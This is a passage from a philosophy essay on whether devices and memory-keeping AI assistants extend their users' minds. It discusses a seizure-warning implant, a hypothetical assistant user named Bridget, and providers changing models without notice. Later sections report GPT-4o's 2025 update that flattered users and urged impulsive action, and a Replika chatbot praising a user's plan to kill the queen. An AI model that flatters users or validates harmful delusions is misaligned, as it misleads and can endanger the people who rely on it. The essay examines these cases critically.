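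On either view of the light, it is fairly easy to say who judged what. The algorithm judged whether a seizure was likely, which Leggett could not have done for herself. She judged how to respond, and could go home, take a tablet, or put off a bath. Once she was used to the device, she may have taken the tablet without thinking, but she understood the reason for the habit and could have explained it to anyone. Her decisions were advised judgments, and the blue light let her make many that she would previously have avoided.

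Leggett's device would have been a stronger case of extension if it had delivered the drug itself. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, describe a similar implant for a woman with severe depression, which reads her brain activity and stimulates her brain whenever the activity crosses a threshold. They suggest that it might satisfy Orestis Palermos's strict condition that the person and the device influence each other continuously. Leggett's device satisfies that condition less well, because it influenced her brain only through her decisions and her medicine. The engineers had also excluded features of the signal that varied with the level of her drugs. Her device is therefore a weaker case of extension because its effect depended on her own judgment.

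### What a feeling of merging can establish

The trust-and-glue conditions don't include how a resource feels to its user. Otto need not feel that he has merged with his notebook, and a person might feel at one with a lucky coin that plays no part in their thinking. Leggett's report can still be indirect evidence that she met the conditions, because someone who says a device became her has probably used it constantly and trusted it, but the report cannot show that meeting the conditions is enough to make the device part of her mind.

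People also say "part of me" about very different things. Three of Gilbert's six participants said it of their epilepsy, including Patient 4, who refused to say it of the device. Leggett compared the device to a teddy bear that was there every night and told Kenneally that the two of them "were calibrated together", which suggests she saw it more as a partner than as a part of herself. Leggett's remarks may be sincere and accurate descriptions of her attachment, but they don't show whether the extended view or the embedded one is correct.

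There are also ordinary reasons to be cautious about Leggett's account. Gilbert first spoke to her in 2015, two years after the removal, when she was describing something she had lost, and memory could have sharpened the contrast between life with and without the implant. *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, the 2023 case report by Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Cook, covers interviews over six years, but with one participant. Press accounts say that she had no seizures while she had the device, but the trial's table lists three. Participants' estimates of their seizure frequency ranged from 6 per cent of the rate the implant recorded to more than 13 times that rate. Seizures are unusually hard to report because they can remove awareness and memory, whereas Leggett was awake for the experiences she described. Even so, Gilbert and colleagues say that first-person accounts alone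 cannot establish whether they are accurate, and that their findings do not generalise to other patients. They also consider Leggett estranged from herself in one respect, because her feeling that nothing could stop her was a distorted view of what she could do.

The participants who hated the device make it even harder to tell from a feeling where the mind ends. If Leggett's sense of merging were evidence that the device was part of her mind, Galvin's sense of an intruder should be evidence that hers was not. But the two devices worked in the same way, and what differed most was what they showed. Leggett's mostly showed blue, while Galvin's often showed red, which was correct information about a condition she did not want to think about. People can also feel alienated from unwelcome thoughts that are clearly their own. The feelings seem to depend on whether a person welcomed the information,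 and this could vary while the device's role in her thinking stayed the same.

### A right to keep the device

Leggett's case has also led to an argument about rights. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their physical and mental integrity but does not define mental integrity. Most philosophers who defend a right to mental integrity understand it as protection against interference with one's mind without consent. They usually mean interference *by* neurotechnology, such as court-ordered brain stimulation for an offender.

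Tesink and colleagues ask what would follow if the extended mind thesis were true, without claiming that it is. They say that, at a minimum, intentionally altering a person's mental states by altering their physical basis infringes the right to mental integrity. If the thesis is true, tearing the museum's address out of Otto's notebook could therefore infringe his right, just as tampering with Inga's memory would infringe hers. Likewise, if Leggett's device had become part of the physical basis of her mental states, taking it out removed part of her mind and would infringe her right even if she had felt no distress afterwards. If the mind is in the brain, the removal would infringe her right only because of its effects on her mental life.

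The case report goes further and argues that the removal did violate the Charter. Ienca compared the removal to taking out someone's organ without consent and told a reporter that only medical necessity could justify it.

Tesink and colleagues refer to electrical currents from the device altering Leggett's mental states, but it sent no currents into her brain. It was therefore a less intimate part of her mental life than the depression implant, and less obviously part of her mind. Someone could also accept everything Leggett said about her loss and still think the extended view unnecessary. She lost her independence and grieved for years, and someone who thinks the mind is in the head can still call this a grave harm. On the extended view, though, she would not have to prove the harm.

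With that addition, Tesink and colleagues conclude, imprisonment could infringe mental integrity in the same way as forced brain stimulation, because prisons separate people from their phones. Critics who already worry about cognitive bloat may take this as a reason to reject the premise. A defender can reply that a right may be infringed with good reason, as prison already infringes the right to liberty, but the right to mental integrity would then do less to set Leggett's case apart.

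A right against interference would not have been enough for her to keep the warnings. If the surgeons had left the implant in place, its battery would have run out, and before then its algorithm might well have needed retraining that nobody was left to do. She needed a working company, or some other body with a duty to maintain the device. Cook has since worked with Stirling, Maturana and colleagues on a less invasive monitoring system that sits under the scalp, described in *Seizure Forecasting Using a Novel Sub-Scalp Ultra-Long Term EEG Monitoring System* (2021). That may make surgery easier to justify, but a user would still rely on someone to keep the system running. A provider that alters a cloud service without telling its users raises a related problem, even though it removes nothing.

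Participants in such trials may also have agreed to removal before joining. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, argue that this does not settle the matter, because nobody can know in advance what it is like to live with a device and depend on it. They distinguish whether the original consent was valid from whether it still binds someone whose agency now includes the device. They concede that a serious illness or a mastectomy can also change a person profoundly, so they rely on extended cognition to explain why implants are special. Their practical proposals are that doctors ask participants for consent again at intervals and treat leaving a study as a separate decision from giving up the implant. People's dependence on their implants is enough to justify both proposals, without extended cognition.

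Leggett's dependence was partly temporary. She began having seizures again after the implant was removed, but she later learned to notice a flip-flopping feeling inside that she had previously been too foggy to recognise. When she is unsure whether to take a tablet, she sometimes asks her husband, who tells her to go with her first instinct. By the time Kenneally's article appeared, she was free of seizures, though she said she would love another device.

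## A language-model assistant that remembers its user

Leggett's light signalled only that a seizure was likely, and she decided what to do. A language-model assistant, a program that answers questions in ordinary language on almost any subject, can supply both the information and the decision. Many assistants also keep notes on their users between conversations. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) quotes OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on this feature: "The more you use ChatGPT, the more useful it becomes."

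Suppose Bridget, a 54-year-old office manager at a housing charity, has used such an assistant every day for two years. She asks it how to deal with a colleague who misses deadlines, and whether to pay off her mortgage early or put more into her pension. Lately she has been asking whether her father, who has started having falls, should move into a care home. Her brother Martin thinks their father should stay where he is.

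### How a note becomes advice

The assistant has two main parts, a language model and a store of text outside it. Engineers fix the model's billions of numerical settings during training, and these do not normally change when Bridget talks to it. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source assistant of this kind called Second Brain Starter, which keeps a user's decisions, preferences and circumstances in text files and connects to her email. The user can set it to do anything from watching passively to working as an active partner.

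A common way to join the two parts is retrieval-augmented generation, which Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) explain in *ChatGPT, extended*. A program cuts the stored text into pieces, and a second model turns each piece into a list of numbers (1,536 in their system), so that pieces with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the program converts it the same way and finds the pieces whose numbers are closest. It sends the language model these pieces, the question and an instruction to use the pieces. The model then builds its reply a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from the most likely continuations of all the text before it.

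When Bridget asks about her mortgage, the program might find her earlier remarks that she hopes to retire at 62 and that her interest rate will rise next spring, and recommend paying off the mortgage first. It had stored both remarks before she asked, but not the recommendation.

### Stored notes and new advice

Some assistants save both what a user tells them and what they infer about her. The trust-and-glue conditions give different results for these two kinds of note and for new advice.

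| Condition | A fact Bridget supplied: she hopes to retire at 62 | A conclusion the software drew: she avoids conflict | New advice: pay off the mortgage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Met for questions about money | Met only in the sense that it often affects the replies | Met: she rarely makes a financial choice without asking |
| Easy access | Mostly met, though a search may miss it | Doubtful: she may not know that it exists | Met, but a second request may produce different advice |
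| Automatic endorsement | Met | Not met unless she sees it | Depends on her habits |
| Past endorsement | Met | Not met | Not met, though she accepted some of the facts behind it |

The fact that Bridget supplied is much like an entry in Otto's notebook. The search can fail, as Smart and his co-authors found when they asked their system about Clark's cat, Lolo. A search through single paragraphs of Clark's writings found a mention of the cat, but a search through whole sections did not, and the model answered as if he had no cat. This is no worse than an ordinary lapse of memory, so it doesn't count much against the note.

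The software's conclusion is a much weaker candidate for one of Bridget's own beliefs. She may ask how to approach her colleague and receive a very mild draft email, without knowing that the software drew on its note that she dislikes conflict. Someone who counts the note as her belief could reply that people pick up some ordinary beliefs without noticing. But the note is about Bridget, and a doctor's file can contain many accurate statements about a patient that the patient doesn't believe.

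New advice raises a problem that Ruth's accountant did not, since he had at least reached a definite conclusion. The model samples from likely continuations, so it might recommend the mortgage if asked on Monday and the pension if asked on Tuesday. If Bridget's standing beliefs include whatever the assistant would say, it is unclear which of these she believed on Sunday. People also give different answers on different days, but we then usually say that they had not made up their minds.

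Osler shows that the line between notes and advice is less clear than the table suggests. She imagines LLM-Otto, who uses a chatbot with a memory where the original Otto used a notebook. He trusts the chatbot and consults it constantly, and it is easy to reach and tailored to him, so on her account his remembering is highly integrated with it. When he asks for his favourite places in New York, the list includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" that doesn't exist. The chatbot might even generate a photograph of him there, which could give him a vivid false memory of a visit. Because the model composes the list instead of copying it, even a request for stored facts can return something new.

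Human memory also fills gaps with inventions, so by the parity principle the chatbot's inventions do not disqualify it. They do make past endorsement more useful than Clark and Chalmers thought, because LLM-Otto once accepted the other places on the list but never the museum. He cannot tell from the reply which places he accepted, but he could if the assistant let him read the saved notes.

### Zhao's three criteria

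Zhao argues that an assistant can gradually go from modelling a person's thinking to being part of it, and calls this process Gradual Cognitive Externalization. The theory rests on functionalism, the view that something is a cognitive function because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Zhao also assumes "no behaviorally invisible residual", meaning that if a function shows itself in behaviour a machine can learn, it requires nothing that behaviour would not reveal.

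The theory has three criteria, and an assistant must meet them all.

The first is two-way adaptation. Bridget's assistant must learn how she makes decisions, beyond what is true of people in general. She must also have adapted to it, so that losing it would harm her performance more than switching between equivalent tools would. These changes must depend on each other over a sustained period, and Zhao suggests at least six months. Zhao measures this dependence by mutual information, which is how much knowing the state of one tells an observer about the state of the other.

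Functional equivalence, the second criterion, requires that blind judges cannot tell the assistant's outputs from hers and that it copes with new situations about as consistently as she does. Its internal representations must also reflect relations in her thinking, such as which options she considers similar. Zhao writes the threshold as

φ(c, A) ≥ (1 − δ) × φ(c, H₀)

where φ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a system performs the function c, A is the assistant, H₀ is the person before she had it, and δ is a tolerance. In Zhao's example, people predict their own scheduling decisions for the next day correctly 75 per cent of the time, with a variation of 8 per cent between individuals. The assistant would then have to predict them correctly 69 per cent of the time.

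The last criterion is causal coupling, which means that a change in the assistant must change what Bridget thinks or does and affect her differently from other users. An experimenter could secretly change the retirement age in her notes from 62 to 67 and see whether her decisions about saving changed. In symbols, P(Hₜ₊₁ | do(Aₜ := a′)) ≠ P(Hₜ₊₁), where "do" means that the experimenter sets the assistant's state instead of observing it.

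On this theory, a notebook is only a tool, because it stores information but does not adapt. Zhao ranks systems on five levels. Notebooks are at the first, autocomplete is at the second, and personal AI assistants are at the third, where a system first becomes part of its user's thinking. Zhao cites Clark and Chalmers's paper as a foundation but uses a competing test, which excludes Otto's notebook, the case they built their argument on, and includes the kind of resource that fits their conditions worst.

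Zhao derives five predictions:

- Systems with long records of a person's behaviour will predict her decisions nearly as well as she can.
- Readers will be unable to tell messages the system writes from messages people write.
- Long-term users' thinking will change in measurable ways that reflect the system.
- Changes in the system and changes in its user will go together.
- Systems will estimate states such as stress and tiredness about as well as a human observer.

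Zhao calls the last prediction the most speculative. The theory would also fail if predictions stopped improving for more than two years despite ten times as much data, or if a system matched someone's behaviour on familiar tasks but failed on related ones the person found easy. Zhao deserves credit for naming such conditions, as few others in this literature do. However, no study has yet measured all three parts of two-way adaptation together.

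Zhao considers the objection that a model of a person is no more part of her than a weather model is part of the atmosphere. Zhao replies that the assistant, unlike a weather model, is inside the process it models because it is in a continuous feedback loop with its user. Zhao then challenges critics to name an observable property that a genuine extension of the mind has and the assistant lacks.

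Suppose Bridget has played chess with a neighbour every week for twenty years. Each has adapted to the other, he can predict her moves in positions neither has seen before, and a change in his play alters hers. Her game would suffer if he moved away. He comes close to meeting all three criteria, yet he is her opponent. The observable difference is clear in his case, since he uses his predictions to beat her. An assistant that served her interests would lack this difference and would resemble Ruth's loyal accountant. We can say that the accountant's conclusions are his own because he has a mind, but it is far less obvious that we can say this of the assistant. Zhao's argument is therefore stronger for assistants than for people, if one accepts functionalism.

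The criteria also work less well for advice. Functional equivalence compares the assistant with Bridget as she was before she had it, which makes sense when it answers routine emails in her style. But she asks about her pension because she had no settled way of deciding about it, so the assistant has little to match. A good adviser would sometimes recommend something she would never have thought of, and would score worse on functional equivalence as a result. The assistant is therefore a better candidate for extending her mind when it writes as she would than when it advises her.

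Zhao also proposes a test for telling extension from deskilling, the loss of ability through lack of practice. If a person and her assistant together do at least as well as she once did alone, she has moved the function rather than lost it. If both she and the pair do worse on new problems, she has been deskilled. The test measures performance sensibly, but Reko and his planner would probably pass it. The pair could manage Bridget's money better than she used to, even if all she did was agree.

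### A sentence that the software finishes

In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence. Thinging with thinging things*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) look at smaller contributions than a finished recommendation. In one example, someone at a conference says that the French philosopher Deleuze is inspiring but that his writing is too … and can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", the word the speaker wanted, and she uses it to finish her sentence.

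They coin the word "midtended" for something between intended, meaning directed from within, and extended. Midtention takes place when contributions from a generative system become part of a person's intentional production of something, while she keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result. They classify it along two dimensions:

- *Depth* is how finely the contributions mix. At the shallow end two people exchange finished texts or whole paragraphs, further in they exchange single words, and at the deepest level the system would connect with the brain.
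- *Width* is how much context the system uses, from the last word typed to everything the user has ever written or read.

Under this scheme, Bridget's questions and answers are only conversation, however much her assistant has stored about her. Midtention would begin if the assistant completed her sentences as she wrote. Say she starts an email to Martin with "I think it would be best if Dad", and the software offers "moved into Oakfield before the winter". She accepts it because she has been leaning that way and the sentence reads well. She had not made up her mind when she began the email, but she has now told her brother that this is what she thinks.

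Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo focus mainly on creative work such as writing and drawing, which they contrast with decision-making, but one of their examples is a decision. A woman in a restaurant is unsure which wine to order, and her AI glasses, which have scanned the menu and store her tastes, whisper the name of a white. She might have chosen that wine herself, or either of two others, if she had noticed it on the list. The company that owns the suggested wine paid for the promotion.

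She had no earlier intention for the whisper to override, so it is hard to say that it replaced her judgment. It also gave her nothing to weigh, so it is not clear that she was advised either. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo say that such a result may not be fully authentic, even if the person feels like its author and is, in their view, the only true agent involved. People may adopt a suggestion because it is close to what they would have thought, because they are lazy, or because they fear their own version would be worse.

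Their definition depends partly on a sense of authorship, which may be its weak point. Leggett's feeling that the device had become part of her did not establish where her mind ended. Bridget's feeling that the sentence was hers is no better evidence, because an experiment that Zhao cites found that writing with a language model can shift people's opinions towards the model's. A better test would be whether Bridget would still stand by the sentence if she knew that the software had also ranked "stayed at home with more help" as a likely ending.

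### Checking and trusting

Automatic endorsement puts Bridget in a dilemma. As with the mortgage adviser, checking what the assistant tells her keeps the assistant outside her mind. If she doesn't check, the assistant may count as part of her mind, but she then takes on its errors as her own beliefs.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues accept the first half of this dilemma in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). They cite measurements in which language models stated confidence of 80 to 100 per cent whether or not they were right. They argue that a user who accepts such output automatically is making a mistake, so a well-used model "is consulted, not extended" and does not meet the classical conditions.

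They support this with evidence of what happens when people do not check. In a 2023 experiment, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. More experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell. Recruiters who received a better AI assessed CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

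Because the argument concerns a "well-used" assistant, it shows that Bridget *ought* not to accept the output automatically, but she may still do so. If she accepts everything, the conditions may be met, and her mind would then have extended, though unwisely. Clark and Chalmers never said that extension had to be wise. Margondai and colleagues partly recognise this and propose a second category, adaptive extension, in which the user's acceptance varies with the system's reliability. They take this from the idea of an AI extender, which does not require automatic endorsement.

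Bridget might escape the dilemma by checking only some things. Margondai and colleagues advise people to save their attention for cases where errors would be serious. She could accept the assistant's reminder of a meeting but check its figures on pension tax. Sensible people treat their own memories the same way. Someone who remembers when her passport expires will still look at it before she books a flight, and nobody concludes that her memory is outside her mind. Clark's later condition requires only that the user does not *usually* scrutinise the resource, and Bridget could meet that.

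The reply works fairly well for facts, and it helps that Bridget can tell which decisions are costly without knowing anything about pensions. But people often have a sense of how sure they are of a memory, which prompts them to check it, and the models' stated confidence gave little such guidance. Those measurements date from 2024, and newer models may do better. A second difficulty is that small pieces of advice can add up to harm. Suppose Bridget asks forty times in a year how to word a message to her father, and each answer is a little more formal than she would have been. No single message would be worth checking, but over the year he might come to find her distant.

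Checking can also make decisions worse. Margondai and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Most of those experiments used simple systems older than current language models. But in a later study, physicians who used GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it scored 74, and the model alone scored 92. If Bridget's assistant is better than she is at pensions, overruling it may leave her worse off.

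Margondai and colleagues note that "judgment" often covers both deciding what one wants and being able to tell whether an answer is correct. Bridget can leave the arithmetic to the assistant and still decide whether a smaller mortgage now matters more to her than a larger income at 75. She doesn't have to outperform the software for the decision to be hers, but she does have to notice that the recommendation depended on this preference. The radiologists couldn't divide their task this way, because whether a mammogram shows a tumour doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

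### Trust and trustworthiness

Clark treated people's checking habits as a good guide to how reliable a source normally is. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues give reasons to doubt this for chatbots. They distinguish trust, an attitude of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. To be trustworthy, a system must be competent at its task and signal what it is not competent to do. Ideally, users would trust a system to the degree that it is trustworthy.

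Heersmink and colleagues argue that several features of chatbots raise trust without making the systems more trustworthy. Answers may appear word by word, as if someone were typing them. They use "I", are easy to read, and sound confident even when they are wrong. Tyler Burge, who devised the arthritis example, argued in 1993 that people are generally entitled to accept an intelligible statement that someone presents as true, because intelligibility suggests a rational source. Heersmink and colleagues reply that a language model can produce intelligible statements without being such a source.

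People who cannot follow an expert's reasoning can often still judge the expert by asking about her record, her interests and what other experts think of her. Heersmink and colleagues think that the opacity of language models makes most of these checks difficult, since users do not know what data the models learned from. That leaves users with two checks, which are comparing an answer with what they already know and looking it up elsewhere.

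Their examples come from 2023. ChatGPT dated the *Mona Lisa* to 1815. When they asked for an essay on the extended mind with references, ChatGPT cited a nonexistent article and Google's Bard cited a nonexistent book. Assistants can now search the web and point to their sources, so Bridget could follow a link to the tax rules. A link would help her much less with the question about her father, because the answer depends on how he would feel in his first month at the home.

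An assistant's memory is another source of misplaced trust. Osler lists remembering personal details among the features that lead people to respond to chatbots socially. If the assistant asks how Bridget's father got on at the hospital, she may well feel that it understands her situation. But the question is only evidence that its memory search works, not that its view of care homes is sound. Like Naeem and Hauser, Heersmink and colleagues want systems to show how confident their answers are. They accept that this would make conversation flow less easily, and Bridget might prefer the smoother version.

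### Digital Andy and an assistant that acts first

Smart and his co-authors, including Clark, built the system that failed to find Lolo by dividing 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, into pieces that a version of GPT-3.5 could draw on when answering questions about his philosophy. They call the combination of the model and the retrieved text Digital Andy, and ask whether the database extends the *model* as the notebook extends Otto.

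They first consider whether the database is redundant. Otto needs his notebook because he cannot remember the address. When they switched off the database and gave the model only a general prompt, it answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name. But when they told it to impersonate Clark, still without the database, it identified Otto correctly. Clark's work was evidently in the model's training data, so the database partly repeated what the model already contained.

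Smart and colleagues conclude that this doesn't matter much. If Inga started using a notebook as Otto does, it would be no less a part of her thinking just because she could remember the address without it. Her memory would matter only if she looked at the notebook and then ignored it. The model does seem to use the retrieved text. Without that text, for example, the model failed to connect a well-known puzzle with the theory of the brain that the puzzle belongs to, which Clark defends.

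This applies to Bridget in two ways. First, she could often have remembered for herself what the assistant reminds her of, but that is no objection to extension. Second, the assistant may retrieve her notes and still give advice that they hardly affect. If it tells her to build up some emergency savings, it might have told anyone the same, without using her hopes of retiring at 62. She could check by asking the question again with the memory switched off. If the answers match, what she had told the assistant did not affect its advice, even if it addressed her personally.

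The agency problem is more serious. Otto looks things up because he wants to go to the museum, but Digital Andy doesn't look anything up. A separate app runs the whole process, receiving the question, searching the database, sending the results to the model and collecting its reply. Smart and colleagues ask why the app should count as part of Digital Andy's extended processing when Digital Andy could equally count as part of the app's. They conclude that Digital Andy probably isn't an extended system, though they note in a footnote that they disagree about how important this problem is and that the view is the lead author's.

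Newer systems avoid the difficulty. In active retrieval, the model itself starts a search when its answer seems likely to be poor, and some models now search the web or call other programs without being told to. By Smart and colleagues' reasoning, these systems are better candidates than Digital Andy for an extended artificial system.

The effect on Bridget is the opposite. Suppose that before she wakes one morning, her assistant reads an email from Oakfield offering a room for her father. It retrieves her notes about his falls and her budget, drafts an acceptance, and asks her to press "send". Bridget is now in Digital Andy's position, because she started nothing and received what the software had assembled. Giving the assistant more control over its searches leaves her with less, and her notes look more like the assistant's external memory than her own. They might belong to both, as Otto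 and his twin shared a notebook.

A defender can reply that people do not deliberately start most of their own memories either. Bridget smells diesel and thinks of her father's van without deciding to. Smart and colleagues also consider George, a helper who fetches information for Otto, and allow that the information might still count as Otto's if George acted on his request or anticipated what he needed. An assistant that reminded Bridget that Oakfield wanted an answer by Friday would be much like George or an unprompted memory, because she would still have to decide what to answer. The draft acceptance comes with the answer already chosen. If she rewrites it or leaves it until she has spoken to her father, she has still made an advised judgment, but if she presses "send" over breakfast, she contributes about as much as Ruth does to her tax return.

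### A delusion with two contributors

The endorsement dilemma assumes that errors start with the assistant, but Osler is more interested in errors that start with the user. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the queen. A court later sentenced him for treason. An assessment after his arrest found that he had psychosis, with delusions and hallucinations.

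In the weeks before, Chail had talked a great deal with Sarai, a chatbot girlfriend on the app Replika. He told it he was a Sith assassin, a kind of villain from the *Star Wars* films, and it said it was impressed. It called his plan wise and told him he was well trained. When he asked whether it still loved him, knowing he was an assassin, it said it did.

Osler works with distributed cognition, a family of theories in which thinking can spread across people and objects to varying degrees. She remains neutral on whether a highly distributed case is also an extended mind in Clark and Chalmers's sense. She argues that Chail's delusion was distributed between him and the chatbot Sarai. He might once have used a diary to plan, and Sarai filled that role but also answered him as a companion. People rely on one another to settle what is real. When Osler hears a ringing, she asks her partner whether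 he hears it too, in case it is her tinnitus. Sarai's agreement may have felt to Chail like such confirmation, though the chatbot had no access to the facts beyond what he typed.

One case cannot show that the chatbot made the difference. Chail was seriously ill, and he might have gone to Windsor without it. Someone who holds the embedded view could also describe Sarai as a bad outside influence, like a friend who eggs a man on. Osler's analysis is more persuasive about where the fault lay. The central false belief was Chail's own, so the usual concern that chatbots invent facts does not cover it. A chatbot that never invented anything about history or geography could still have agreed with him. By the usual measures, such as easy access, frequent use and personal tailoring, Chail was closely integrated with the chatbot, and this seems to have made his thinking worse.

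Something much milder could happen to Bridget. She mostly mentions Martin to the assistant when he has annoyed her, so her notes say that he forgot their father's prescription in March and cancelled a visit in May. Each note is true, and she consciously accepted it when she typed it, so the notes meet all four conditions, including past endorsement. When she asks whether she is being unreasonable about him, the program searches for everything relevant and finds two years of complaints. The model will probably use them to write a sympathetic reply, and she will feel surer than before.

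Osler has described a similar effect in Apple Photos, which assembles pictures of family Christmases into montages. People rarely photograph arguments, so the montage suggests a happier family than the real one. Bridget's notes are selective in the opposite direction. Long-married couples who remember together can correct each other, though they may also talk each other into a shared mistake. The assistant cannot mention the Sundays when Martin took their father out to lunch, because Bridget never wrote them down. She could ask it to put his side of the argument, and it would produce something plausible, but she would have to ring him to find out about the Sundays.

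## An assistant whose provider changes it without the user's consent

Bridget can correct the notes she knows about, but she doesn't control the language model that turns them into advice. A company runs the model on its own computers and can replace it without asking her. Otto's notebook didn't raise this problem, because nobody else had the right to write in it. Third-party control is the power of someone other than the user, usually the provider, to alter, monitor or withdraw a resource. OpenAI has used that power over ChatGPT several times since the spring of 2025.

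### GPT-4o's flattery, withdrawal and retirement

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT for most users, without announcing the change beforehand. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company expected the change to be fairly subtle, but the updated model flattered its users, a fault AI developers call sycophancy. It also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong, and they rewrote the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day.

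OpenAI then explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that the update had been "overly flattering or agreeable" and that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. It published a fuller account on 2 May. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial had liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to announce even subtle changes in future.

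OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and each ChatGPT account lost GPT-4o and seven other models when it received the new one. According to release notes quoted in Willison's (2025) blog post *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, users' old conversations would switch automatically to the closest GPT-5 equivalent. OpenAI gave users no notice period. Sherwood News' *OpenAI backtracks on plan to mothball old AI models after user outcry* reports that OpenAI mentioned the withdrawal in passing during the launch broadcast, while an employee had GPT-5 write a "eulogy" for the old models.

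Many users objected, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes his admission that "suddenly deprecating old models that users depended on in their workflows was a mistake". On 12 August OpenAI restored GPT-4o for all paying users. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again.

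On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users fifteen days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 per cent of them still chose it each day. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) estimate that this was 800,000 people. Their existing conversations were moved to newer models. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* assures users that the background they have shared can carry over. It also concedes that losing a model may be disappointing, especially if it played a role in "how you thought through ideas".

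OpenAI made other changes during 2026, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What OpenAI told users |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Shortened the time GPT-5.2 spends reasoning in two settings and, by mistake, in a third | An entry dated 4 February explained that users preferred faster answers and that OpenAI had now restored the third setting |
| 10 February | Adjusted how GPT-5.2 Instant answers requests for advice, so that the most important information more reliably comes first | A note on the same day |
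| 11 March | Withdrew GPT-5.1 | Existing conversations would continue automatically on named newer models |
| 27 June and 26 August | Dates set for withdrawing GPT-4.5 and o3 | 30 and 90 days' notice, both given on 28 May |

Much of the protest over GPT-4o concerned its warmth and usefulness for creative work. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who wrote that any model can say "I love you" but only GPT-4o made them feel it. People can usually sense a change of tone but may miss a change in the substance of advice, particularly when the old and new advice both sound reasonable.

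### Investment advice that reverses overnight

Suppose Bridget can choose how to split her pension fund between shares and bonds. For a year her assistant has advised her to keep 80 per cent in shares, since she won't retire for eight years and prices would have time to recover from a fall. She asks again each month and follows the answer. Then the provider replaces the model. The next time she asks, the assistant has the same notes about her but recommends 40 per cent, because a fall close to retirement would do lasting damage. She doesn't remember last month's figure, so she moves the money.

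Neither recommendation is foolish. If the assistant is part of Bridget's mind, she believed on Monday that she should hold mostly shares and on Tuesday that she should not, with no new information and no sense of having reconsidered. If the assistant is her adviser, the adviser has changed and she has just kept following it.

The extended description explains the transfer simply, by saying that Bridget moved the money because she thought 40 per cent was right, much as Otto walked to 53rd Street because he thought the museum was there. But Clark and Chalmers defended this kind of explanation for Otto by arguing that his notebook is a constant in his life, so mentioning it every time is pointless. Bridget's assistant was not constant, and an explanation of why she moved the money that Tuesday rather than a month earlier has to mention the new model, because nothing in her plans or notes accounts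 for the timing.

A defender could reply that if a surgeon altered Inga's memory on Monday night, we would need to mention the surgeon to explain why she went to the wrong street, but we would still say she believed the museum was there. This is a fair reply, so the transfer alone cannot show which description is better.

Bridget's later behaviour fits the adviser description better. If Martin asks why she moved the money, she will probably say that the assistant recommended it. If she scrolls back and finds last month's figure, she will ask the assistant why its answer is different, whereas someone who finds she has changed her own mind tries to remember why. Thousands of other users may have moved their pensions in the same direction that morning, which is easy to predict if they all consult the same adviser but would be a strange coincidence if each had simply changed their mind. A defender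 of the extended-mind view could say that the users share a part of their minds, as Otto and Ingo share a notebook in Gertler's example, but that explains the coincidence only by pointing to the common source.

The extended description works better for a user who has stopped thinking of the assistant as separate. She would tell Martin "I've decided to be more careful" and mean it. We might still want to know how far the change had reached. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) addresses a similar question about people who perform worse after losing an AI system. It separates their dependence on the missing resource from changes that a history of using it has produced in them.

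The same distinction applies to Bridget. If someone took the assistant away on Tuesday evening and asked her how to split a pension, she might well argue for shares, repeating reasons she had picked up over the year. Six months later, after many conversations with the new model, she might argue for bonds unaided. On the extended view she changed her mind both times, but she could defend her new opinion only the second time, and a theory of advice needs some way to distinguish the two cases.

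Twin Otto, who was identical to Otto except for what his notebook said, seems to support the extended description, because Bridget was also the same from the skin inwards on Monday night and Tuesday morning but would have acted differently. But Twin Otto wrote the wrong address himself, and it will still be in his notebook next week. His mistake is part of his own history, as a misremembered address would be, whereas Bridget's new figure is not part of hers in that way. A closer comparison would be an Otto whose notebook someone else had altered during the night.

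### The surgeon and the company

Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that Inga's memory is safer than a notebook, which someone might take away. They reply that a surgeon might tamper with her brain, or she might have too much to drink, and that "the mere possibility of such tampering is not enough to deny her the belief". The reply is about whether people can rely on access to their information. Clark and Chalmers separately ask whether Otto would believe a new entry if someone tampered with his notebook, and leave that question open.

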